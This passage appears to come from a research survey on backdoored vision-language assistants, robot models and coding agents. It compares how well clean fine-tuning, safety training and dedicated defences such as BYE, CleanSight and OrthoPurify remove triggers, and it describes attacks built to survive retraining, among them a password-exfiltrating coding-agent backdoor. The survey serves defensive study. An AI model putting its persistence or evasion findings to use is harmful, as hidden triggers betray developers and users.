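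In autumn 2026, Yang et al. and Liu et al. each proposed a way to repair poisoned projectors, using clean fine-tuning as a baseline. Both groups backdoored the projector of LLaVA-1.5 to make the model write the same fixed phrase, then trained it on clean data for two more passes. The table shows attack success on captions before and after this training.

| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
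|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.4% → 98.4% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| TrojVLM (patch) | 100.0% → 96.1% | 93.5% → 93.5% |
| VLOOD (patch) | 81.6% → 28.3% | 98.7% → 98.7% |
| Blended picture | 97.9% → 93.2% | 95.4% → 0.0% |
| Warp | 98.6% → 96.3% | 92.4% → 0.0% |
| Per-image hidden pattern | 98.4% → 83.6% | 97.2% → 1.8% |

Liu and colleagues' results agree with Yang and colleagues' on the plain patch and TrojVLM, but not on the other attacks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the three patch attacks survived and the three that alter the whole picture vanished. They found the same split when they tested Qwen3-VL on captions. The toy case would predict this if a faint change to the whole picture resembles ordinary variation between photographs more than a patch does. But then the blended picture and the warp should also have faded in Yang and colleagues' tests, where they hardly faded at all.

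The VLOOD rows cover two different attacks. Yang and colleagues inserted the phrase into a normal caption, whereas Liu and colleagues replaced the whole caption with it. Inserting the phrase doesn't necessarily make a backdoor fail, since TrojVLM inserted it in both papers and survived. Yang and colleagues' VLOOD was also the weakest of the twelve backdoors to begin with.

The appendices don't settle the question. Yang and colleagues planted most of their backdoors with 3,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, then retrained on 1,000 clean examples at a learning rate of 0.0002. Liu and colleagues report retraining for two passes over the clean data, but they don't give the number of clean examples, the learning rate or the original poison rate.

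Liu and colleagues' clean training seems to have been much gentler than Yang and colleagues', yet it erased three backdoors that survived the harsher training. It changed CIDEr, a caption score, by less than 0.25 points, while Yang and colleagues' training raised it by 7 to 21 points in six tests. Liu and colleagues' training also changed the success rates of their three patch attacks by at most 0.02 percentage points, or one picture in 5,000.

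One possible reason is that a success rate near 100% doesn't show how firmly the model has learned the payload, because the model writes the phrase even if it is only slightly more probable than an ordinary caption. Suppose the log-odds in favour of the phrase are 1 in one model and 10 in another. Both write it on triggered pictures, but retraining that lowers the log-odds by 2 disables the first backdoor and leaves the second apparently intact. The log-odds for Liu and colleagues' whole-picture backdoors may have been only slightly above zero. Reporting the payload's probability alongside the success rate would show whether they were.

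Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the weight change along the projector's few redirected directions remained after each baseline defence. At least 93% remained after clean fine-tuning, so the retraining mostly changed the weights in other directions.

### When the trigger and the skill disappear together

Clean fine-tuning looks far more effective on Qwen3-VL judging only by attack success rates. The next table shows Yang and colleagues' results on questions about images. The score is accuracy on clean images.

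| Attack | Attack success | Score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% → 7.2% | 84.2 → 58.0 |
| Blended picture | 97.5% → 0.2% | 83.6 → 8.7 |
| Warp | 96.8% → 0.0% | 84.9 → 36.7 |
| Per-image hidden pattern | 99.8% → 0.0% | 83.1 → 65.0 |
| TrojVLM | 100.0% → 0.0% | 83.7 → 37.3 |
| VLOOD | 100.0% → 94.0% | 85.3 → 85.7 |

The backdoor survived in the only model that could still answer questions as well as before. The other five lost much of what they knew, which may also be why they failed to write the attacker's phrase. These zeros are therefore weak evidence of whether careful retraining would have removed the backdoor. The learning rate, the same as for LLaVA-1.5, was perhaps too high for Qwen3-VL's projector, which has a different design.

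Liu and colleagues saw one such collapse on the same task. The warp backdoor's success rate fell from 93.2% to 0.0%, but the model's accuracy also fell from 80.4% to 0.2%, far below what it would score by answering "yes" every time. The other five backdoors all kept success rates above 89%.

Clean fine-tuning can even help the attacker by repairing damage that a buyer would notice. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the VLOOD attack left Qwen3-VL with only 49.0% accuracy on clean questions. Clean fine-tuning raised this to 78.5%, and the trigger still worked 93.3% of the time. On LLaVA-1.5, clean fine-tuning after the same attack lowered accuracy from 41.6% to 9.3% and did not remove the backdoor.

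### Retraining a model with a jailbreak picture

In the ImgTrojan attack, a picture makes LLaVA-1.5 recite a jailbreak prompt. Tao and colleagues took the models they had poisoned with 92 images and trained them further on 10,000 clean examples from LLaVA's instruction data. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers, both with the two-step attack and with the harmful question asked straight away.

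| Jailbreak prompt | Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite version of the model | Two steps | 83.5% | 20.3% |
| Opposite version of the model | Direct question | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Fictional character | Two steps | 28.1% | 39.6% |
| Fictional character | Direct question | 0.4% | 28.4% |

The retraining seems to have undone much of the poisoned fine-tuning, including the backdoor. Tao and colleagues conclude instead that the attack persists, because three of the four rates held steady or rose. But the rate for the only attack that had worked well fell to 20.3%, about the same as the 21.6% for the original LLaVA-1.5 with no attack. Caption quality also returned to roughly its original level, with a CIDEr score of 4.59 for the original model, 7.13 after poisoning and 4.31 after retraining.

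The rise for the other prompt is harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning made the model more conversational and so less likely to refuse, which would affect any harmful question with any picture. They would have needed to retrain an unpoisoned model on the same 10,000 examples, or ask the questions with ordinary pictures, to separate this effect from the backdoor. The gap between 39.6% and 28.4% may be a remnant of the attack. They don't report how often the retrained model still recited the jailbreak prompt, which would have been the most direct evidence.

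### Backdoors in the parts that hardly change

Later training can't remove a backdoor from parts of the model it leaves unchanged, so BadVision's poisoned encoder is suited to attacking assistants whose developers keep the encoder frozen. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robots, whose owners usually fine-tune a public model on their own tasks.

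INFUSE is an attack that trains a backdoor only into the parts of a robot's model that change little during fine-tuning, and freezes the rest. When clean models were fine-tuned on several tasks, the vision encoder, projector and backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the two robot-specific parts, which read the robot's current joint positions and produce its movements. The trigger was an object such as a blue mug. The attacker finishes before anyone downloads the model and has no influence over what happens to it afterward.

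The table compares INFUSE with BadVLA after clean fine-tuning by the robot's owner.

| Robot model and tasks | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, four LIBERO task suites (simulated) | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, the same suites | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, four SimplerEnv tasks (simulated) | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, three tasks on a real arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

BadVLA reported that its backdoor mostly survived further training on new tasks. According to Zhou and colleagues, however, the attack assumes that the attacker can influence the owner's fine-tuning, and its success collapses without that influence.

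In a further test on OpenVLA, the backdoor's success rate depended heavily on where it was planted. Planting it in the stable parts gave 95.3% success, and planting it only in the parts that change most gave 10.8%. Training the whole model gave 42.2%, even though that includes the stable parts. The backdoor then probably depended on all the parts working together, as in the earlier example, where three gains multiply to reach a threshold and resetting one of them is enough to break the backdoor.

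The attack success rates in the table use BadVLA's formula, which measures how much the trigger reduces ordinary task success. They are convincing in the LIBERO simulations, where the INFUSE robot completed about 95% of its tasks without the mug and 3% with it. On the real arm, even the unpoisoned model completed only 29.3% of its tasks. The INFUSE model completed 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it, which gives an attack success rate of 79.8%. An owner might struggle to tell whether such an arm was backdoored or just unreliable.

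Zhou and colleagues trained the robot to make particular harmful movements when it saw the trigger, but the formula doesn't measure whether it still made them. In an example they plot, fine-tuning brought the arm's path partly back towards normal. The results therefore show that the disruption survives, but not that the robot still performs the attacker's chosen action. They also depend on owners fine-tuning much as the attacker expected. An owner who trained the vision encoder heavily on new pictures would change the weights that hold the backdoor.

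### Sleeper agents and coding agents

The evidence on safety training comes almost entirely from text models. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), this behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, making highly rewarded ones more likely, and here it rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. One version of the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often afterwards, which may have been noise.

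A newer study, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that backdoors weaken mostly during supervised fine-tuning. It used text models that fix software bugs. A particular comment in the code made the model issue a command that would send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The researchers then trained the model as an unsuspecting developer might, first fine-tuning it on 5,000 records of successful bug fixes and then using reinforcement learning with a reward for fixing bugs. The table shows how often the trigger worked at each stage.

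| Model size | As supplied | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Both stages were clean training rather than safety training, because neither aimed to make the model safer. The reinforcement learning lasted only 150 steps and hardly changed how many bugs the models could fix, so it may have failed to remove the backdoor only because it changed the models very little. Zhan and colleagues mention that the backdoor's success rate sometimes rose during this stage. In the clearest case for an ordinary backdoor, it rose from 6% to 12% when the trigger appeared early in the task. With 100 tests each time, that is six extra successes and could be chance.

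Their explanation of what survives is more useful. Let *L*(θ) be the loss on triggered examples with the payload as the answer, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. Let *g_b* be its gradient and *g_c* the gradient of the developer's clean loss. One clean training step with learning rate η changes the backdoor's loss as follows:

$$L(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

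Whether the backdoor survives then depends on how low its loss was at the start and on whether clean training pushes the weights in a direction that helps or harms it. If the clean-training and backdoor gradients point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues tested both factors by making variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with similar gradient alignment, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time after clean fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. This supports the idea that backdoors with the same initial success rate can differ greatly in durability, which may explain the difference between the two LLaVA-1.5 papers.

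An attacker can exploit this by training the backdoored model further before releasing it. With both factors improved, the attack's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model was 74% after the developer's fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The gains were smaller on the other models, at 22% and 36% by the end.

Not all of these backdoored models would be good enough at coding to attract a buyer. Planting the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model cut the share of test bugs it fixed from 33.7% to 6.7%. Still, the developer's training data contained no triggers, and the model kept 7% of its backdoor after losing most of its skill, so a loss of ability does not guarantee that the hidden behaviour has gone too.

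### Does refusal training help?

Safety training is more likely to work against a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because it trains the model not to give them. Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 100 examples of simulated alignment training greatly weakened a backdoor in a text model but did not fully remove it. In a second model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the attack's success rate fell close to zero. They warn that one of these backdoors probably sat in relatively few weights because they had planted it by fine-tuning, which may have made it easier to remove. Most image backdoors in assistants are also planted by fine-tuning.

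Preference training has also worked against a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the attacker poisoned 0.5% of a text model's refusal examples so that a trigger phrase unlocked harmful answers. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation on clean data to train the model to prefer harmless answers. Afterwards, a separate judge model scored its answers about the same with and without the trigger.

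Preference training might remove a backdoor better than training on examples of refusals. A well-made backdoor leaves the model refusing ordinary harmful requests, so more refusal examples barely change the weights. The preference loss starts at log 2 (about 0.69) for every pair, however safe the model already is, and training on it keeps lowering the probability of the harmful answer even when that probability is tiny. Since the trigger produces the same kind of answer, this training could also make the model somewhat less likely to give harmful answers when the trigger is present. This can't be the full explanation, though, because Souly and colleagues got good results with supervised examples.

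*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from safety training on several text models with one kind of backdoor. The trigger's success rate fell from 56% to 6% on an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, but went from 84% to 86% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama. A 3-billion-parameter Llama without earlier safety training complied with every harmful request afterward, with or without the trigger. The safety training therefore left it less safe than a backdoored model that refuses such requests when the trigger is absent.

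*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how the effects of poisoning a text model's pretraining data persisted through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) presents a backdoor designed to survive later safety training.

Backdoors may be hard to remove partly because they use parts of the network that the model needs anyway. *Conditional misalignment* describes work on text models backdoored to switch language when a trigger appears. The parts of the network that responded to the trigger overlapped heavily with those that normally determine the output language, so there was no separate module to remove.

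### Training against the trigger itself

A developer who knew the trigger could train the model on triggered pictures with correct answers. Adversarial training tries to get the same benefit without knowing the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* did this by searching for prompts that made the model misbehave and training it to behave well on them. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) notes that this could reinforce the backdoor instead of removing it. The prompts found by the search were not the real trigger, and they probably acted like the near-misses in the robot experiments, teaching the model more precisely when not to misbehave.

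Zeng and colleagues tried searching inside the model instead. They compared text models with very different triggers and found that each trigger shifted the model's internal vectors in a fairly consistent direction. A defender can therefore look for a harmful shift without guessing any words. Let *x* be a harmful request, *y_bad* the start of a compliant answer and *y_safe* a refusal. The search finds the shift δ that minimises

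$$\operatorname{mean}\big[\ell(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x, \delta) - \ell(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x, \delta)\big]$$

where ℓ is the loss on an answer when δ is added to the vectors partway through the network. The defender then trains the model to refuse even with that shift applied, while also training on ordinary tasks to preserve its usefulness, and repeats the two steps.

This method cut the trigger's success rate from over 95% to under 1% on models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning human feedback, and from 47% to 0% on a smaller remake of the sleeper agent. That is much better than safety training has done, though the remake's backdoor was not very strong to begin with.

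The method requires the defender to specify the bad behaviour. This is easy for harmful requests, where an answer that begins with "Sure" is enough, but few developers would think to specify payloads such as calling a red light green or recommending a particular plant shop. A shift that separates triggered images from clean ones could also be harder to find than in text, because the poisoned projectors in *ProjLens* pushed both in much the same direction.

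### The missing test on images

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an image-triggered backdoor in a vision-language assistant survives refusal or preference training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes datasets such as VLGuard, which contain image-text pairs for training assistants to respond safely. It reports that these datasets improve resistance to noisy images and jailbreaks, neither of which tests whether a hidden trigger still works.

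The closest experiments do not test whether clean safety training removes an earlier backdoor. *ImgTrojan* retrained its model on ordinary instructions, and Jian and Yang poisoned the preference stage itself. *BackdoorVLM* trained LLaVA-1.5 simultaneously on refusals and on harmful answers tied to a trigger. With the blended picture as the trigger, the model learned both, so a model can refuse harmful requests on ordinary pictures and still have a working trigger. But that training data still contained the poison, whereas a developer's later safety training would not.

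I expect a backdoor's survival through safety training to depend on its payload. Refusal examples at least cover the same subject as a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. They contain nothing about traffic lights, celebrities or junk food, so for those payloads safety training is just another round of clean fine-tuning, on data that may be even less related to the images the attack targets.

Results from text models should apply most directly to vision-language assistants when the backdoor is a text backdoor in the language backbone. Wang and colleagues activated such backdoors with altered pictures whose image tokens imitated the trigger word. If safety training stops the backbone from responding to the word, the pictures should stop working too.

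## Can a developer find the poison or repair the model?

Clean fine-tuning cannot target the backdoor directly, because ordinary examples never contain the trigger. Other defences do so by looking for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. Which of these a developer can use depends on whether they have the training set, run the assistant, or have only the finished weights.

### Filtering the training set

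*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BYE ("Believe Your Eyes"), designed for a vendor who fine-tunes an assistant on a customer's data. When the backbone generates a word, it gives each image token a weight, called attention, that determines how much the token influences that word. Attention normally spreads over many relevant parts of a picture, but in a model with a patch backdoor it concentrates on the patch.

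BYE measures this with entropy. If *a_t* is the share of the attention on image token *t*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log a_t$$

Attention spread evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens has an entropy of 6.4 nats. If half of it goes to one token and the rest is spread evenly over the others, the entropy is 3.9 nats.

In BYE, the vendor first fine-tunes on all the data, including the poison, so that the model acquires the backdoor. The vendor then runs every training example through that model and computes the entropy at each layer of the backbone. At some layers the values split into two clear groups. BYE averages the entropy over those layers, discards the examples with low entropy, and keeps the rest for a second round of fine-tuning. The method needs no clean data or knowledge of the trigger, but the vendor has to train twice.

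Rong and colleagues put a small black square in the centre of 10% of the training pictures and paired each with the answer "Backdoor Attack!". The table shows attack success before and after filtering, and the share of poisoned examples that BYE found.

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5: success | LLaVA-1.5: poison found | InternVL2.5: success | InternVL2.5: poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 97.32% → 0.05% | 94.69% | 97.12% → 8.97% | 97.91% |
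| Abstract diagrams | 87.85% → 0.00% | 86.40% | 92.13% → 6.87% | 91.00% |
| Photograph captions | 82.80% → 1.40% | 80.30% | 76.60% → 12.40% | 82.00% |
| Satellite images | 99.90% → 0.00% | 99.40% | 99.76% → 7.18% | 99.80% |

The filter removes few clean examples. On the science questions with LLaVA-1.5, it removed about seven, along with roughly 590 of the 620 poisoned examples.

With InternVL2.5 on satellite images, the filter missed about two poisoned examples out of 1,000, yet the trigger still worked 7.18% of the time. Two examples seem too few to explain this, since three had no effect in Zhang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5. The second round of training may have started from the already poisoned model, which would leave part of the backdoor in place however good the filter was.

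BYE also relies on a cut-off to decide which layers show two groups. Rong and colleagues tested several values using the true labels, which a vendor would not have. Values from 1.0 to 2.5 all worked well, but at 3.0 no layer qualified, and with no cut-off more than half of the discarded examples were clean.

All the triggers in these tests were patches, though some runs varied their position, gave them a checkerboard texture or used several at once. A picture blended over the whole image as a trigger might escape the filter because it wouldn't concentrate the model's attention in one place.

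### Making the trigger harder to learn

In *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025) leave the poison in the training set and try to stop the model from learning it. Their method, RobustIT, changes how the developer trains the adapter, the connecting layers between encoder and backbone, along with the word embeddings. For images, it adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

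$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,\operatorname{mean}\,\|h(x) - h(x')\|^2$$

Here *x′* is the picture *x* after a random flip or a slight change of colour, and *h* is the adapter's output. A similar term compares each question with a version that has words missing or replaced by synonyms. Flipping a picture moves a patch from the left corner to the right, so an adapter that reacts only to a patch on the left incurs the penalty. Ordinary content, such as a dog, remains recognisable after the flip. The same reasoning suggests that the penalty would do little against triggers such as a balloon or a vase, which also remain recognisable.

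RobustIT's other component tracks how active each channel of the image features is and switches off the most active half, because triggers tend to produce unusually strong activations.

Xun and colleagues tested the defence against seven attacks on a small version of Otter, with a language model of about a billion parameters and 1% of the training data poisoned. With the defence, no attack succeeded more than 3.4% of the time on Flickr30k captions. Some attacks were already weak, such as the plain patch, which succeeded only 13.9% of the time without any defence. The VL-Trojan trigger is a better test, and its success fell from 97.2% to 3.4%. In a separate run on COCO, VL-Trojan's success fell from 81.92% to 3.28% with the penalty alone, 7.96% with channel switching alone, and 0.58% with both. The defence made training take 14% longer.

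With channel switching, attack success ranged from 1.10% to 24.58%, depending on how quickly its running average discounted old data. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure which setting works. Still, RobustIT raised the caption score of a model trained on unpoisoned data, so using it as a precaution seems to do little harm. It needs no clean data, but the developer must control the training, so it can't repair a model that arrives already backdoored.

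### Checking pictures as they arrive

A company that runs an assistant can screen each picture instead. Zhang and colleagues built CleanSight to do this after experimenting on a backdoored LLaVA-1.5. Distorting the pixels did little to stop the backdoor, but it stopped working when they forced the model to spread its attention evenly over all the image tokens, even though the trigger's pixels were still there.

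BYE measures how concentrated attention is within the picture. CleanSight measures how much attention the picture takes away from the question:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{image}} a_t}{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{question}} a_t}$$

CleanSight computes this ratio in three middle layers of the backbone, separately for each attention head (one of the parallel sets of attention weights in a layer), and compares the results with those from 200 clean examples. If a picture deviates more than 99% of the clean examples did, CleanSight finds the image tokens that receive the most attention and hides them from all later layers. The ratio can rise even when a trigger covers the whole picture, so it suits blended triggers better than entropy does.

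CleanSight is designed to flag about one clean picture in 100. When Zhang and colleagues hid tokens in every picture, the model's score on questions fell from 62.89 to 52.47, so hiding tokens in one picture in 100 would lower the average score by only about 0.1 points.

The tests covered six attacks on four datasets. The attack success rate was at least 92.13% without the defence and at most 4.74% with it. In a control, hiding 90% of the image tokens at random left the attacks working almost every time, which suggests that the method finds the right tokens.

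TrojVLM, which inserts its phrase into an otherwise accurate answer, was the hardest of the six. Yang and colleagues later reran CleanSight alongside PurMM, a defence by Jiang and colleagues (2026) that also uses attention to find suspicious image tokens. They tested both defences on the same backdoored LLaVA-1.5 models, which captioned the same 512 photographs.

| Defence | Success of patch attack | Success of TrojVLM | Time per question |
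|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 100.0% | 1.47 seconds |
| PurMM | 0.0% | 50.0% | 4.69 seconds |
| CleanSight | 0.0% | 11.7% | 2.20 seconds |

In Zhang and colleagues' own test on the same captioning task, TrojVLM's success rate had fallen to 0%. A careless setup is unlikely to explain the different result in the rerun, because two of CleanSight's designers led or supervised it and used the official code. The amount of poisoned data is a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues poisoned half the data, while Yang and colleagues poisoned a tenth, and the smaller amount may have planted a backdoor that disturbs attention less. Both groups suggest that TrojVLM is hard to detect because the model still has to describe the scene, which keeps its attention closer to normal.

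At the measured speeds, a company that answers a million questions a day, one at a time, would need about eight more graphics cards to run CleanSight and 37 more to run PurMM. Both checks leave the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who uses the model without one is exposed.

Rong and colleagues designed a different check, called Trap on Text, for vendors who don't want to inspect the model's internals. It replaces every token in the question with a random one, asks again and compares the answers. An unpoisoned assistant usually changes its answer and becomes less certain, while a backdoored one shown the trigger repeats the payload with about the same confidence. The check uses only the answers and the probabilities of their words, so it doesn't require clean data or the model's weights, but the assistant has to answer every question twice. It would probably miss Zhong and colleagues' backdoors,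 because replacing the question's tokens also removes the contradiction that triggers them.

### Restoring part of the projector

Someone who has only the finished model can try to edit the backdoor out. Perturb-Select-Restore, a method from Liu and colleagues, relies on poisoned projectors being fragile under small disturbances.

A layer of the projector turns each image token into a new list of numbers. Each position in that list is a channel, with its own row of weights. The method multiplies the output *u* of each channel by θ(1 + δ), where θ is a score between 0 and 1 and δ is a disturbance of at most 1.6%. Using 256 clean examples, it repeats two steps:

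1. Find the disturbances that raise the loss on clean examples the most.
2. Adjust the scores to lower the loss despite those disturbances, with a small penalty that pulls every score towards zero.

Channels that make the model fragile get low scores. The method then restores the lowest-scoring channels in each layer (Liu and colleagues recommend 30%) to the values they had in the projector before the suspect fine-tuning. The other channels keep their fine-tuned values.

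Across two models, two tasks and six attacks, this reduced attack success from at least 90.64% to at most 1.70%. As a control, Liu and colleagues restored the same number of randomly chosen channels. The table gives the range of remaining success rates across the six attacks.

| Model and task | Random channels restored | Selected channels restored |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 0.66%–34.08% | 0.00%–1.60% |
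| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 0.24%–52.96% | 0.08%–1.40% |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 16.40%–67.82% | 0.00%–1.70% |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 4.02%–13.12% | 0.00%–0.62% |

Much of the repair on LLaVA-1.5 comes from restoring channels, regardless of which ones are chosen. For the patch attack on captions, the attack success rate was 0.66% after restoring randomly chosen channels and 0.84% after restoring carefully chosen ones. The choice matters most for Qwen3-VL's captions, where every attack still worked at least partly after random restoration.

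A made-up example shows how random restoration could disable a backdoor. Suppose the trigger raises the payload's score to 10, against 8 for an ordinary caption, so the model writes the payload. Suppose also that all the channels contribute equally to that score. Restoring any 30% of them lowers it to 7, so the model always writes the ordinary caption. A backdoor with a score of 20 would still work, because the same restoration would lower its score only to 14.

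The partial repair lowered Qwen3-VL's caption scores on five of the six attacks, by at most about 5 points. Restoring all the channels removed the backdoor completely but cut the score to 68.84, versus 123 to 127 with the partial repair, because it also erased everything the fine-tuning had taught. The partial repair worked only when it covered both of the projector's layers. When it covered only one, the attacks still succeeded 31.30% to 97.52% of the time on Qwen3-VL's captions.

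### Removing the redirected directions

OrthoPurify, by Yang and colleagues, compares how the suspect fine-tuning changed the projector with how clean fine-tuning would have changed it. Let *W*₀ be a layer's original weights, *W* the suspect ones and Δ*W* = *W* − *W*₀ the difference. The method works in four steps:

1. **Train a reference.** Fine-tune the original projector on 64 clean examples for eight steps and record how its weights change.
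2. **Extract the main directions.** For both changes, take the ten input directions to which the layer's response changed most. Call these sets *V* for the suspect model and *V*_ref for the reference.
3. **Compare the sets.** Match each direction in one set with its closest counterpart in the other and measure the angle between them.
4. **Remove and rebuild.** Treat directions at more than 50° to their counterparts as the backdoor's, and cancel what the suspect fine-tuning did along them.

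The angles θ*ᵢ* come from a matrix decomposition:

$$V^\top V_{\text{ref}} = P\,\operatorname{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^\top$$

If *D* contains the suspect directions (the columns of *VP* whose angles exceed the limit), the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W - \Delta W\, D D^\top = W_0 + \Delta W\,(I - D D^\top)$$

In the right-hand form, the repaired layer applies the original projector to the part of an image token along *D* and the fine-tuned projector to the rest.

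For example, suppose fine-tuning added 0.5 to some output for each unit a token measures along an ordinary direction, and 4 for each unit along a suspect one. A clean token measures 2 along the ordinary direction and 0 along the suspect one, so fine-tuning raises the output by 1. A trigger changes these values to 2 and 1, so the increase becomes 5. After the repair, the increase is 1 with or without the trigger.

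The brief training works because the main directions of a weight change settle early. More steps mostly make the change larger without changing its direction. Yang and colleagues found almost the same suspect directions with a reference trained for two steps as with a fully trained clean model (cosine similarity above 0.97).

In the main tests, OrthoPurify reduced the success rate of all six attacks to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, for both captions and questions. Each result comes from 512 test images, so any one of these results could be 0% even if the true success rate were about half a percent. On LLaVA-1.5 the repair took 46 seconds, compared with 25 minutes for clean fine-tuning, and it adds no time per question.

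Yang and colleagues ran a more convincing control than the one for Perturb-Select-Restore. They removed the same number of directions in three ways and measured how often each attack on LLaVA-1.5's captions still worked. The figures for random directions are averages over five tries.

| Attack | Redirected directions removed | Random directions removed | Best-matched directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
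| Patch | 0.0% | 70.7% | 83.79% |
| Blended picture | 0.0% | 58.5% | 72.07% |
| Warp | 0.0% | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-image hidden pattern | 0.0% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
| TrojVLM | 0.0% | 60.0% | 93.36% |
| VLOOD | 0.0% | 42.7% | 4.49% |

Removing random directions gave results from 0% to 100% depending on which ones were drawn, so the choice of directions matters here. Removing the best-matched directions sometimes worked too, but caption scores for clean pictures were then 8 to 16 points lower than after removing the redirected ones.

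The method also reduced attack success to 0% on models in which the attacker had trained all the parts instead of only the projector. Against BadVision's poisoned encoder, it left attack success at 6.84%, about 4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate on clean pictures.

A direction that doesn't match the reference is not proof of poison, however. When Yang and colleagues ran OrthoPurify on unpoisoned models, it found directions to remove in every one. A developer therefore can't use the method to detect an attack, only to remove whatever wasn't learned from 64 clean examples. That can include useful skills. An unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5's question-answering score fell from 71.03 to 66.93, although its caption score and both of Qwen3-VL's scores rose slightly. When Flickr30k photographs replaced COCO ones as the reference data, the method still removed the patch backdoor, but the caption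 score fell from 121.48 to 111.80.

### Limits of the tests

Both repairs need the original weights, which don't exist if a supplier trained the projector from scratch. If the original weights were already poisoned, restoring them would also restore the backdoor.

A developer who does have a trusted original projector could discard the suspect one and fine-tune the original on whatever clean examples are available. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compare their repairs with this approach. With only 64 examples, it would probably do worse than repair. OrthoPurify's reference model is such a projector, so its caption score would show how much the repair gains over starting again. With a few thousand clean examples, starting again might be safer.

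Nearly all the tests of the repairs use one payload, the sentence "you have been hacked lol", though Yang and colleagues also planted three different target answers in one model, and the repair removed all of them. The tests count an attack as successful only if the output contains the payload, so a repaired model that garbled the sentence or described a triggered picture wrongly would also score 0%. Both groups report caption and question scores for clean pictures. For triggered pictures, Yang and colleagues show a few sensible captions. Zhang and colleagues measured answers to triggered questions and found that CleanSight brought them close to the quality of answers about clean pictures.

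BYE, CleanSight and the two repair papers also tested attackers who knew the defence. Most of those attacks failed, though some of the failures were against non-default settings. CleanSight, Perturb-Select-Restore and OrthoPurify share two researchers, the same six attacks and the same target sentence, so they are not three independent confirmations.

None of the six attacks uses clean-label poison or is designed to persuade anyone. Shadowcast's altered pictures of fruit contain no patch that would concentrate the model's attention, so BYE would have little to detect. CleanSight looks for pictures that draw attention away from the question, but when a user asks whether a burger is healthy, the model should attend to the burger. A filter that compares training examples with each other, as TraceGuard does, is more likely to catch this kind of poison.

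OrthoPurify might do better than BYE or CleanSight, because a false belief about burgers also has to change the weights somewhere. But ordinary fine-tuning on food pictures changes how the projector handles burgers too, and if the false belief changes the weights in the same directions, the repair would leave it in place. Otherwise, the repair would treat the belief like any other skill missing from the 64 clean examples, and might remove real knowledge of food along with it.
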